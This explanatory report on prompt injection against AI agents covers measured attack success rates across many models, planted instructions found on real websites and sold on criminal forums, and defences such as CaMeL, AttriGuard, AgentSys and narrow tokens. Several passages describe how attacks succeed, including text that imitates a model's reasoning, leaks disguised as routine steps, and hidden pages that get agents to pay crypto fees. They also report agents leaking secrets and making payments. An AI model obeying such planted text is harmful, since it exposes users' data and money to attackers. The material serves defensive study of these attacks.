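An intruder could use an open model server to reach a company's other systems. LeakIX says that Ollama often runs with full administrator rights and broad access to an internal network, and Cohen and Fogel warn that intruders could move on to databases and cloud services. But LeakIX, Cohen and Fogel, SentinelLABS, Marr, GreyNoise and Cyera describe no case in which an intruder went from an open model server into a real company's internal network.

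Honeypots and internet scans would be unlikely to reveal a break-in that went from an exposed model server into a company's network. A honeypot normally has no company network behind it, and a responsible scanner stops once the server has answered. The evidence would come from a company that had investigated its own break-in and published the details, as Salesloft did after the Drift theft.

How far an intruder could get also depends on the machine. Unrestricted use of a model doesn't by itself give an intruder control of the computer it runs on. That takes another flaw, such as the one from 2024 that LeakIX still found on about 1,000 servers. An intruder with full control of the machine can't reach other systems from it if the manufacturer keeps Ollama on an isolated cloud machine with no stored keys, but can attack the order database next if the developer installed Ollama on a machine that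 can connect to it.

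## How often planted instructions work, and who uses them

An attacker who plants instructions in an email or a web page needs the model to follow them, unlike an intruder on an open model server. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Published rates for recent models range from 0.2% to 91.4% and depend heavily on the attacks used as well as on the model.

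### FrontierBreach

The widest recent comparison is *FrontierBreach* by PromptArmor, the firm that found the unresolved Rovo flaw. It plants attacks in tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from professional work. An agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy, for example. The planted text is meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as leaking data, helping to install ransomware (software that locks a company's files until it pays) or changing a system without permission. PromptArmor generated the attacks with software, based on techniques from its own research, and used fixed rules to check automatically whether each one had worked.

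Each model was tested on every case five times, with reasoning effort set to medium. Every published rate matches a whole number of successes out of 210 runs, which suggests there were 42 cases. The list covered 22 models on 22 November 2026.

| Model | Maker | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
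| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 30.0% | ±6.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 30.5% | ±6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
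| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 36.2% | ±6.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 37.1% | ±6.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 38.6% | ±6.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | 49.5% | ±7.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Beam 1.0 501B A23B | Reflection | 72.9% | ±6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

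Attacks succeeded in an average of 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models. That average appears to exclude Gemini 4 Carbon, since it matches the mean of the other 21 models' rates.

Newer models often did much better than their predecessors. OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, so a company can't assume that an upgrade makes its agent safer. The order at the top of the list is uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval, 0.2% to 4.6%, overlaps with Gemini 4 Argon's, and the intervals of GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models also overlap. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the published intervals are about as wide as 200 independent runs would give, and five runs of the same case aren't independent.

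PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in attacks that work. It promotes the test as having the highest success rates against every leading maker's models. Every test case contained an attack, so the 34.9% doesn't measure how often an office agent meets one.

### What competitions and laboratories report

People had a lower success rate in a public competition run by Gray Swan, another AI security firm. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them, or about 3%, succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. A model's capability did not reliably predict how well it resisted attacks. The competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, so its rates are lower than a set of prepared attacks would produce.

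Anthropic also uses a test from Gray Swan to compare its models with its competitors'. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the test has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates within 15 attempts of 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Schneier, a security specialist, considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

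Planted instructions have a success rate of 0.2% against Claude Opus 5 in one test and 10.0% in the other. The tests use different attacks, tasks and settings, so neither gives a general rate for the model. In both, Claude Opus 5 resists planted text better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that on 7 October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. If these scores are the shares of attacks that failed, planted instructions succeeded in about 2.9% of attempts and direct injections in 0.01%. The direct injection score alone would therefore greatly understate the risk from a company's incoming email.

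VentureBeat compared what four laboratories publish and found no common measure. Anthropic reported results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how they changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score of 0.963 for connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, and Google claimed increased resistance without giving numbers.

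The result also depends on whether the laboratory tests the model alone or the whole product. The Space Lab reports that in Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without the product's safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. A company that builds its own agent on the same model doesn't necessarily get those safeguards.

### Why a low rate may not protect a public endpoint

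A public endpoint accepts more than one request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% success rate, 30 attempts give about a 52% chance of at least one success. That chance ranges from about 6% at the lower end of the rate's interval (0.2%) to about 76% at the upper end (4.6%). These figures are only an illustration, because PromptArmor planted its attacks in work material and did not send them to an endpoint as requests.

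Real attempts are not independent. Schneier notes that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 15 attempts would be about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. As an extreme example, if one of PromptArmor's 42 cases worked every time and the other 41 never did, the average would also be 2.4%. An attacker could then fail 30 times on the other cases, even though the weak one would work on the first try.

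Thirty attempts may also be the same attack reworded 30 times. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden of two programs that generate attacks automatically. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then attacked it in new ways. The new attacks worked in up to 19 of 40 tasks on the version trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 on the other version. The researchers think this is partly because a program that finds a trick tends to repeat it in new words. The test was small, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. A vendor that says it tested an agent against thousands of attacks may therefore have tested it against fewer distinct tricks.

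Attackers can improve their later attempts by learning from each refusal, as Jain and colleagues found when one model attacked another over several rounds. In the study that Help Net Security describes, ready-made attacks got past specially trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because a model without the special training was weak on them.

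Persistence also helps people who talk to a model directly. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models for the technology company Cisco, with single requests and with longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate was higher in longer conversations, rising from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell for three Amazon models. Many of these attacks were attempts to get forbidden content such as hate speech, which Willison would call jailbreaking, so the percentages don't measure how often a caller could steal records.

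An attacker can also practise on a model outside the company's systems. Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks from its competition on all 13 models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% across the other 12. Attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Someone who perfects an attack against a resistant model on their own account may then need only one request to the company's endpoint.

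Detection and rate limits reduce the attacker's chances. If a company allows an unknown caller only five attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 52% to about 11%. If it allows 30 but has a one-in-ten chance of noticing each failed attempt and blocking the caller, the chance falls to about 19%. Both results assume that the attacker can't return under another name. That is reasonable for the manufacturer's two hundred suppliers, who each have a login, but not for a chatbot that anyone can open. Such limits also do little against a stranger who sends one email to each of 30 companies, because each company sees only one attempt.

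### How much the wording matters

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, kept the attacker's goal the same and changed how the planted text presented it. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret it was not supposed to send elsewhere. They ran the agent on six models, all old or small by current standards: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

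GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of openly worded attack in all 200 trials. The researchers then disguised the same leak as a routine technical step, or made the attacker's destination look like a trusted one. With these versions, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial with the two most effective ones. Five of the six models were vulnerable to these rewordings, but the versions that worked varied by model.

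When Rahman and Kim made small changes to the wording of one of the strongest attacks, the success rates of the five new versions against GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried two of these versions at random would have had an 82% chance that at least one worked, and one who tried three would have had a 96% chance. These estimates rest on only five versions of one attack, but they show why a test with a single wording can make an attack seem more or less effective than it is.

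Inventing a new pretext was much harder. The researchers wrote 13, and none worked in 130 trials. When they put some of the same ideas into a page that had already worked, success rates reached 60%. A working page is therefore valuable to other attackers, who can adapt it without understanding why it works.

None of the 48 valid trials in ChatGPT succeeded, although the attacks had worked on a model that developers reach through OpenAI's API. Rahman and Kim could not determine why. ChatGPT may have had extra safeguards or used a different model, so results from one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

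*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 25% to 75% of trials, depending on the wording. With only 20 trials for each version, the difference was not statistically significant. The position of the instructions had a clearer effect. Instructions in the first tool result worked in 60% of trials, those in the second in 20%, and those in the fourth never, mostly because the agent had finished its task before it reached the later text. In 13 of the 20 trials with instructions in the second result, it never read them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not carry out the attacker's goal in any trial, partly because it used its tools less readily.

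### Why models misjudge who is speaking

Rahman and Kim also removed the instruction to keep the secret confidential, which made little difference. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials with the instruction and 38.1% without it. The model apparently treated the planted text as part of its task, rather than weighing it against the confidentiality rule and choosing wrongly.

Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion helps explain this. To measure how a model identifies the source of a text, they placed identical passages of ordinary web text under different labels, such as the user's request, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple program, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

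They then ran the probe on the model gpt-oss-20b, using a conversation about gardening. When text in the style of the model's reasoning was correctly labelled, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that it was the model's own reasoning. Without any labels, the average was 83%. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, it was again 85%, so the style had overridden the label.

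Attackers can make planted instructions work more often by imitating a speaker the model trusts. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5) in an agent that summarised a web page and could open a file of secrets. Ordinary planted commands succeeded in 26% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on the other models. When the page also contained text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rates rose to between 56% and 70%.

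The imitation worked even when its argument was absurd. In a related test, removing the style but keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style matters more than the argument. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data with more ordinary planted commands, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

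Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that identifies a passage as coming from a web page and one that has only learned to recognise familiar attacks. Both would score well on a test made of familiar attacks, but only the first would resist a new one. GPT-4o looks like the second kind, because its result went from 0% to 100% when only the wording changed. The newest models have not had the same tests, so their lower rates could reflect improvement at identifying where text comes from, more training on known attacks, or both.

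### Planted instructions on real web pages

Two searches published in April 2026 looked for planted instructions outside the laboratory. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases common in prompt injections. Its Gemini model then judged whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

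Many of the remaining passages were pranks, such as one asking AI assistants to change their tone. Other site owners wanted assistants to add context to a summary, recommend their business or avoid their pages. One passage was meant to waste an agent's time by sending it to a page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data, and some told an agent to delete the files on its user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and found little sign of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

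The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the totals, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. The search also left out most social media, sites that require a login, and instructions in unusual wording. Emails like the one in EchoLeak and shared documents like the one in GeminiJack would never appear in a web archive, so the search can't show how often attackers use them.

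Mayur Sewani of the security firm Forcepoint looked for similar phrases on live websites. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten cases:

- Two sought money, one through a $5,000 PayPal payment and the other through a donation link.
- One asked for an API key, one tried to get files deleted, and one directed agents to a site's administration page.
- Two tried to stop an assistant from answering.
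- Three tried to change its answer, for example by promoting the site or its author.

Some of these look less threatening than Sewani suggests. One called for a poem about corn, and another for the word "cows" in every summary. The text requesting an API key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Sewani writes that each case ends with an agent taking a real action, but doesn't identify any agent that did so, any victim or any loss. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages.

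The two firms differ somewhat on how organised this activity is. Sewani found the same template on several sites and took it as a sign of shared tools, although people copying each other's pranks could also explain it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither firm found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

A case from July 2026 looks more like crime. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security firm Zscaler found two hostile websites, one of which pretended to offer a software library. Hidden instructions directed AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tried the page on 26 models in an isolated test, and four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler also linked the person behind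 the site to ten GitHub repositories connected with similar pages.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested, so SC Media does not report a confirmed loss. Zscaler suspects the attacker kept the fees low, between $1 and $5, to stay within an agent's spending limit and avoid fraud alerts. If so, a victim might not notice the payment or bother to report it.

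### What criminals sell

The evidence from August 2026 comes from criminal forums rather than websites. Underhill (2026) reported on 13 August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals are developing tools for planting instructions aimed at AI agents. This suggests that they intend to use such tools, but it doesn't show how often anyone uses them or whether they work.

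A report by the security firm Trellix, published a day earlier, describes what criminals were already selling. ITmedia's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える？* lists tools for planning attacks and avoiding detection, chatbots without safety limits, and stolen access to AI services. One chatbot cost $8 a month. A program called APEX AI was advertised as able to produce a plan of attack for any company the buyer named, but Trellix could not confirm that it worked. The products ITmedia describes use AI to attack companies, but none of them plants instructions for a company's agent to read.

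Another firm, Bitsight, followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. The figure combines all three subjects, so it doesn't show how much of the increase concerned planted instructions. Forum members may also discuss agents because they want to use them rather than attack them. One seller, for instance, offered a hacking agent that runs on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines.

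Criminals can also put hostile instructions in an add-on for an agent and wait for someone to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security firm ESET examined 900,000 "skills", small components that give an agent new abilities. During the first half of 2026, the number ESET blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to more than 3,000. Some could steal data or override the user's instructions, while others installed ordinary malware. ESET counted skills in public collections, so its figures don't show how many companies had installed them.

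## Defences and the routes they close

### What the NCSC argues

Companies can make planted instructions less likely to work, but David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that they may never be able to stop them all. Developers can train a model to prefer its operator's instructions, label outside text as data or scan it for attacks, but none of these is a permanent fix like the one for SQL injection. David C advises companies to treat prompt injection as a permanent risk, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

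Laboratories point to falling attack success rates, such as the 0.2% for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5. David C asks a different question, which is whether anyone can guarantee a rate of zero. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that even a defence that catches 99% of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. That standard is fair for a public endpoint where anyone can keep trying, but it seems too strict for an internal assistant whose attackers get few attempts and no feedback.

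*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such persistence helps by giving an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. Ready-made attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time against a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist planted text, while adapted attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time. Three filters that stopped at least 95% of ready-made attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash let through between 30% and 82% of adapted ones. The attacker also knew the user's task and could see which actions the defence had blocked, an advantage real attackers would rarely have.

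David C therefore wants companies to rely mainly on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what a system can do, whatever the model outputs. He links his advice to TS 104 223, a standard from the European body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. He still thinks it is worth marking outside text as data, but he warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. He advises companies to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed calls may reveal it early. He fears a repeat of the years around 2010, when attacks peaked against websites that had adopted databases without protecting them.

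### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on an idea Willison proposed two years earlier, in which one model plans and uses the tools without ever reading untrusted text, and a second model with no tools reads that text. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan one step at a time. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it.

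Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer asks the supplier assistant to send a bracket drawing to the contact named in Thursday's quote, and the quote contains planted instructions to send every supplier's contract to a stranger.

1. The planning model receives the buyer's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the quote, extracts the contact's address, fetches the drawing and sends it.
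2. The interpreter finds the quote and stores its text with a tag marking it as outside mail. The planning model doesn't see the text.
3. The reading model receives the quote and a request for one email address. It can't search for contracts or send anything, so the most the planted text can achieve here is to make it return the stranger's address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from outside mail. It then fetches the drawing, with a tag that allows only staff and approved suppliers to read it.
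5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which is also ordinary code. The stranger is not an approved supplier, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the buyer to approve it.

The planted text could not add a search for contracts, because the planning model had finished the program before either model read the quote. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can change a value in CaMeL's program but cannot give the planning model instructions. Without the check in the last step, though, the change of address would still have sent the drawing to the stranger. Debenedetti and colleagues found this weakness in Willison's original design.

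The policy must cover every way of sending data. If the chat window loads images from the web, the reading model could put private details into an image address in its answer, as in EchoLeak, so the company would have to apply the same check to anything the window displays.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, the public set of agent tasks that Meta also uses, is the usual test for such defences. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. In later tests, CaMeL was similarly secure but completed far fewer tasks. The table shows two groups' results for CaMeL and for their own defences, AttriGuard and AgentSys.

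| Tested by | Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| | | CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% |
| | | AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| | | CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| | | AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |

Both groups had a reason to want CaMeL to look impractical, but a study co-written by one of CaMeL's designers reached a similar result. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models on professional tasks that several agents share. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

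Much of the loss comes from planning in advance, because the planning model has to write one complete, valid program before the tools return any results. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL often ended a task with raw search results instead of an answer, or left out a necessary later action. An ordinary agent at the manufacturer could open a quote, read that the price is per box of fifty and adjust its comparison, but CaMeL's planner has to include that adjustment in the program beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL could complete a reasonable number of tasks.

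Strict policies reduce usefulness further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks. With the policy checks on, it stopped every attack but completed only 18 of 48 harmless runs, about half as many as with the checks off. Without the checks, a few attacks succeeded. In two of these, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, giving the attacker the control CaMeL is meant to prevent.

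CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, it used 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an undefended agent for the median task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, He et al. found that the average task took 165 seconds instead of 11. The company must also write the policies and keep them up to date. For the manufacturer, that means deciding who may receive each kind of drawing, price and contract.

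### What CaMeL does not stop

CaMeL can't check whether the information in a document is true. If a supplier's email gives a false delivery date or claims that a rival has stopped making brackets, the reading model may repeat it in the answer. The tag shows that the claim came from outside mail, but no forbidden action takes place, so the interpreter has nothing to block. The buyer may then choose the wrong supplier. A company can reduce this risk by showing the source beside each claim and checking important ones against its own records.

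The protection also fails if the user lets a document decide what to do. According to Garby and colleagues, in one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, the user asked the agent to make a payment following instructions in a file that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers don't count this as an attack they set out to stop, but an accounts department that asks an agent to pay whatever an invoice says would be exposed to it. In the other attack, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted this as achieving the attacker's goal.

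Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program sets a value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret price is below €10. If the price is €10 or more, the line that changes the value never runs, and CaMeL doesn't tag the value as secret. Anyone who sees "yes" then knows the price is at least €10. Garby and colleagues illustrate the flaw with an example program and don't report a theft that used it, but the flaw shows that the interpreter needs as much scrutiny as any other security software.

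Connecting several CaMeL agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database, a second sent messages and a third coordinated them. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted, and it didn't change their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

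Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The success rate against Claude Fable 5 fell from 1.5% to zero, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks in this test may have been too weak for GPT-5.5. They also ran CaMeL without security policies, so the 0.0% result doesn't show that multi-CaMeL would stop an attacker from replacing an address in an otherwise legitimate plan.

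CaMeL also does not establish who is asking. It trusts the request, which makes sense when the request comes from a buyer, but on the manufacturer's public endpoint it comes from a supplier's agent. A dishonest supplier could ask for a competitor's prices, and the planning model might write a program to fetch them. The policy check could stop the program from releasing them, but only if each price has a tag naming the supplier who may see it and the system knows which supplier is calling. The check would not stop someone who had stolen the competitor's login.

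### AttriGuard and AgentSys

AttriGuard and AgentSys, both from 2026, let an agent adjust its plan as it works. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, checks what caused an agent to propose a tool call. It rewrites the outside text to keep the facts but sound less like a command, then runs the model again with the same request, the same earlier steps and the rewritten text. If the model proposes the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If the model no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard blocks the call on the assumption that planted text caused it. When the two runs propose the same tool with different details, another model decides whether the difference matters.

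Suppose a supplier's email presents forwarding all contracts to an outside address as a routine audit step. The model would receive a rewritten version stating that the email describes such a step. If the buyer asked only for a summary, the model has no other reason to send anything, so it should not forward the contracts in the second run.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on four models with 882 attacks from AgentDojo and 400 from Agent Security Bench. None of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded. The tests left out attacks that only change an answer and cases where the user lets a document decide what to do, both of which CaMeL also fails to stop. With AttriGuard, agents completed more tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the table shows, but on Llama 3.3 the share completed fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. Tasks took about three times as long as without a defence.

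AttriGuard let through 6.6% of attacks on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama when the attacker had 200 attempts. Every successful attack got the agent to visit a particular website by suggesting that more information was available there. The visit looked like a sensible part of the user's task, so it appeared in the second run too. Such a visit may be harmless, but an agent that writes the addresses it opens can leak data in them, as Rovo did.

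AgentSys, from Wen and colleagues, keeps most outside text away from the main agent. Before the main agent calls a tool, it lists the fields it expects back, such as a supplier's name, a unit price and a delivery date. A temporary worker agent reads the full result and returns only those fields, in a fixed format. AgentSys discards the rest of the text along with the worker, so instructions in an email can't stay in the main agent's context and affect later decisions. If the worker tries to take an action with outside effects, such as sending an email, another model checks the action against the user's request without seeing the outside text. If that model rejects the action, AgentSys removes anything that looks like an instruction from the text, and the worker tries again.

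Most of the benefit comes from using separate worker agents. Even without any checks, they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o mini from 30.7% to 2.2%. With the full version, 0.8% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 4.3% on Agent Security Bench. This version used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent and roughly half as many as CaMeL in the same test.

The fields can still carry an attack. A supplier's name is text, so someone can write an instruction in its place. The main agent also accepts any answer in a readable format, so a manipulated worker can add a field that nobody requested. Wen and colleagues wrote an attack that tried to do this, and 1.4% of attempts succeeded. When a program kept revising the attack, the success rate was 2.1% overall and 6.9% on banking tasks. If an instruction reaches the main agent, AgentSys has no further check to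 stop it, because it examines only the actions that workers propose.

The results don't show whether AgentSys or AttriGuard is safer. The attacker in the tests by He and colleagues had more information than the one in the tests by Wen and colleagues, and the tests used different models. Both sets of results also come from the defences' own designers. For the manufacturer, AgentSys would suit work with predictable fields, such as reading invoices. AttriGuard would suit tasks where the agent has to read whole documents, provided the company can accept the delay and an occasional wrongly blocked action. Neither would stop a caller who lies about who they are, because both judge actions by the caller's request and assume the caller is entitled to make it.

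### Where the Rule of Two fits badly

Meta's Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data, and the ability to send or change something. A company can apply the rule when designing an agent, without special software. If the manufacturer's internal assistant reads suppliers' emails and company contracts, it must not be able to send email or load external images.

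The rule can be too strict because it applies regardless of how much data an agent can reach. The public supplier assistant has all three properties, so a person would have to supervise it. But if the database lets each session read only the calling supplier's own orders, a successful injection gets that supplier only data it could have asked for. Supervising every reply would remove most of the reason to build the assistant.

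Meta's rule can also be too loose. Meta accepts that it won't prevent false answers, but it can also allow harmful actions. An agent that reads suppliers' messages and books delivery slots, but sees no private records, seems to pass, yet one planted message could make it fill the warehouse's calendar with false bookings.

Counting properties by session misses attacks that span several sessions, such as the memory corruption that Chu describes. An agent could read a hostile email in a session where it can't send anything, store part of the text, and act on it in a later session where it can. The two sessions combined break the rule even though each one follows it. Several agents can also break the rule together. In OMNI-LEAK, one agent read the planted text and the private table, and another sent the email. A company therefore has to apply the rule to the combined properties of all sessions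 and agents that share memory or exchange messages.

### Verified callers and narrow tokens

To protect the route through callers, the manufacturer should give each supplier its own key, so that nobody can claim another's identity, as an attacker could in BodySnatcher. But a key identifies only the agent that calls, and A2A can't verify whom an intermediary is acting for. If a haulage company's agent passes on a supplier's question, the manufacturer should treat the haulage company as the caller, unless the question comes with proof from the supplier that the manufacturer can check.

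Once the manufacturer knows who the caller is, it can give the assistant a token for that caller alone. When supplier 17 asks about an order, a separate program could issue a token that lets the assistant read only supplier 17's orders for ten minutes, with the database enforcing the limit. Even if the supplier's message takes complete control of the model, the model can't use that token to read anyone else's prices. This follows the rule David C passes on, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it processes.

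Such a token also limits the damage if someone steals it. The thieves in the Drift case had days to copy Salesforce records, and a ten-minute token for one supplier would have given them little. But a short lifetime doesn't help if the connector keeps a long-lived refresh token on the same server, because an intruder can steal that and use it to get new tokens. The program that issues tokens also becomes a valuable target, so the manufacturer should keep it on a different machine from the model.

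Narrow tokens suit some tasks better than others. A supplier asking about its own order needs little access, but a buyer comparing prices needs the assistant to read several suppliers' quotes at once. The manufacturer could give that session read-only access to bracket quotes, which would keep planted text away from payroll records and payments. It couldn't isolate the quotes from each other, because the assistant has to read them together to compare them.

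For tools connected through MCP, the protocol covers only part of this. Its June 2025 revision requires a server that uses authorisation to accept only tokens issued for that server, and forbids it to pass a caller's token to the system behind it. Otherwise, a token meant for a calendar server might also open the order database. But authorisation is optional in that revision, so a server can follow the standard and still accept requests from anyone. And if the server uses one powerful account for all callers, a supplier who has logged in correctly may see everything that account can reach unless the server itself checks each request.

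### Outgoing connections and human approval

Even if an attacker controls the model, the company can limit where data goes by allowing connections only to addresses the assistant needs. This limit should cover the whole server, including email recipients, page-opening tools like Rovo's, and DNS lookups like those in SalesBleed.

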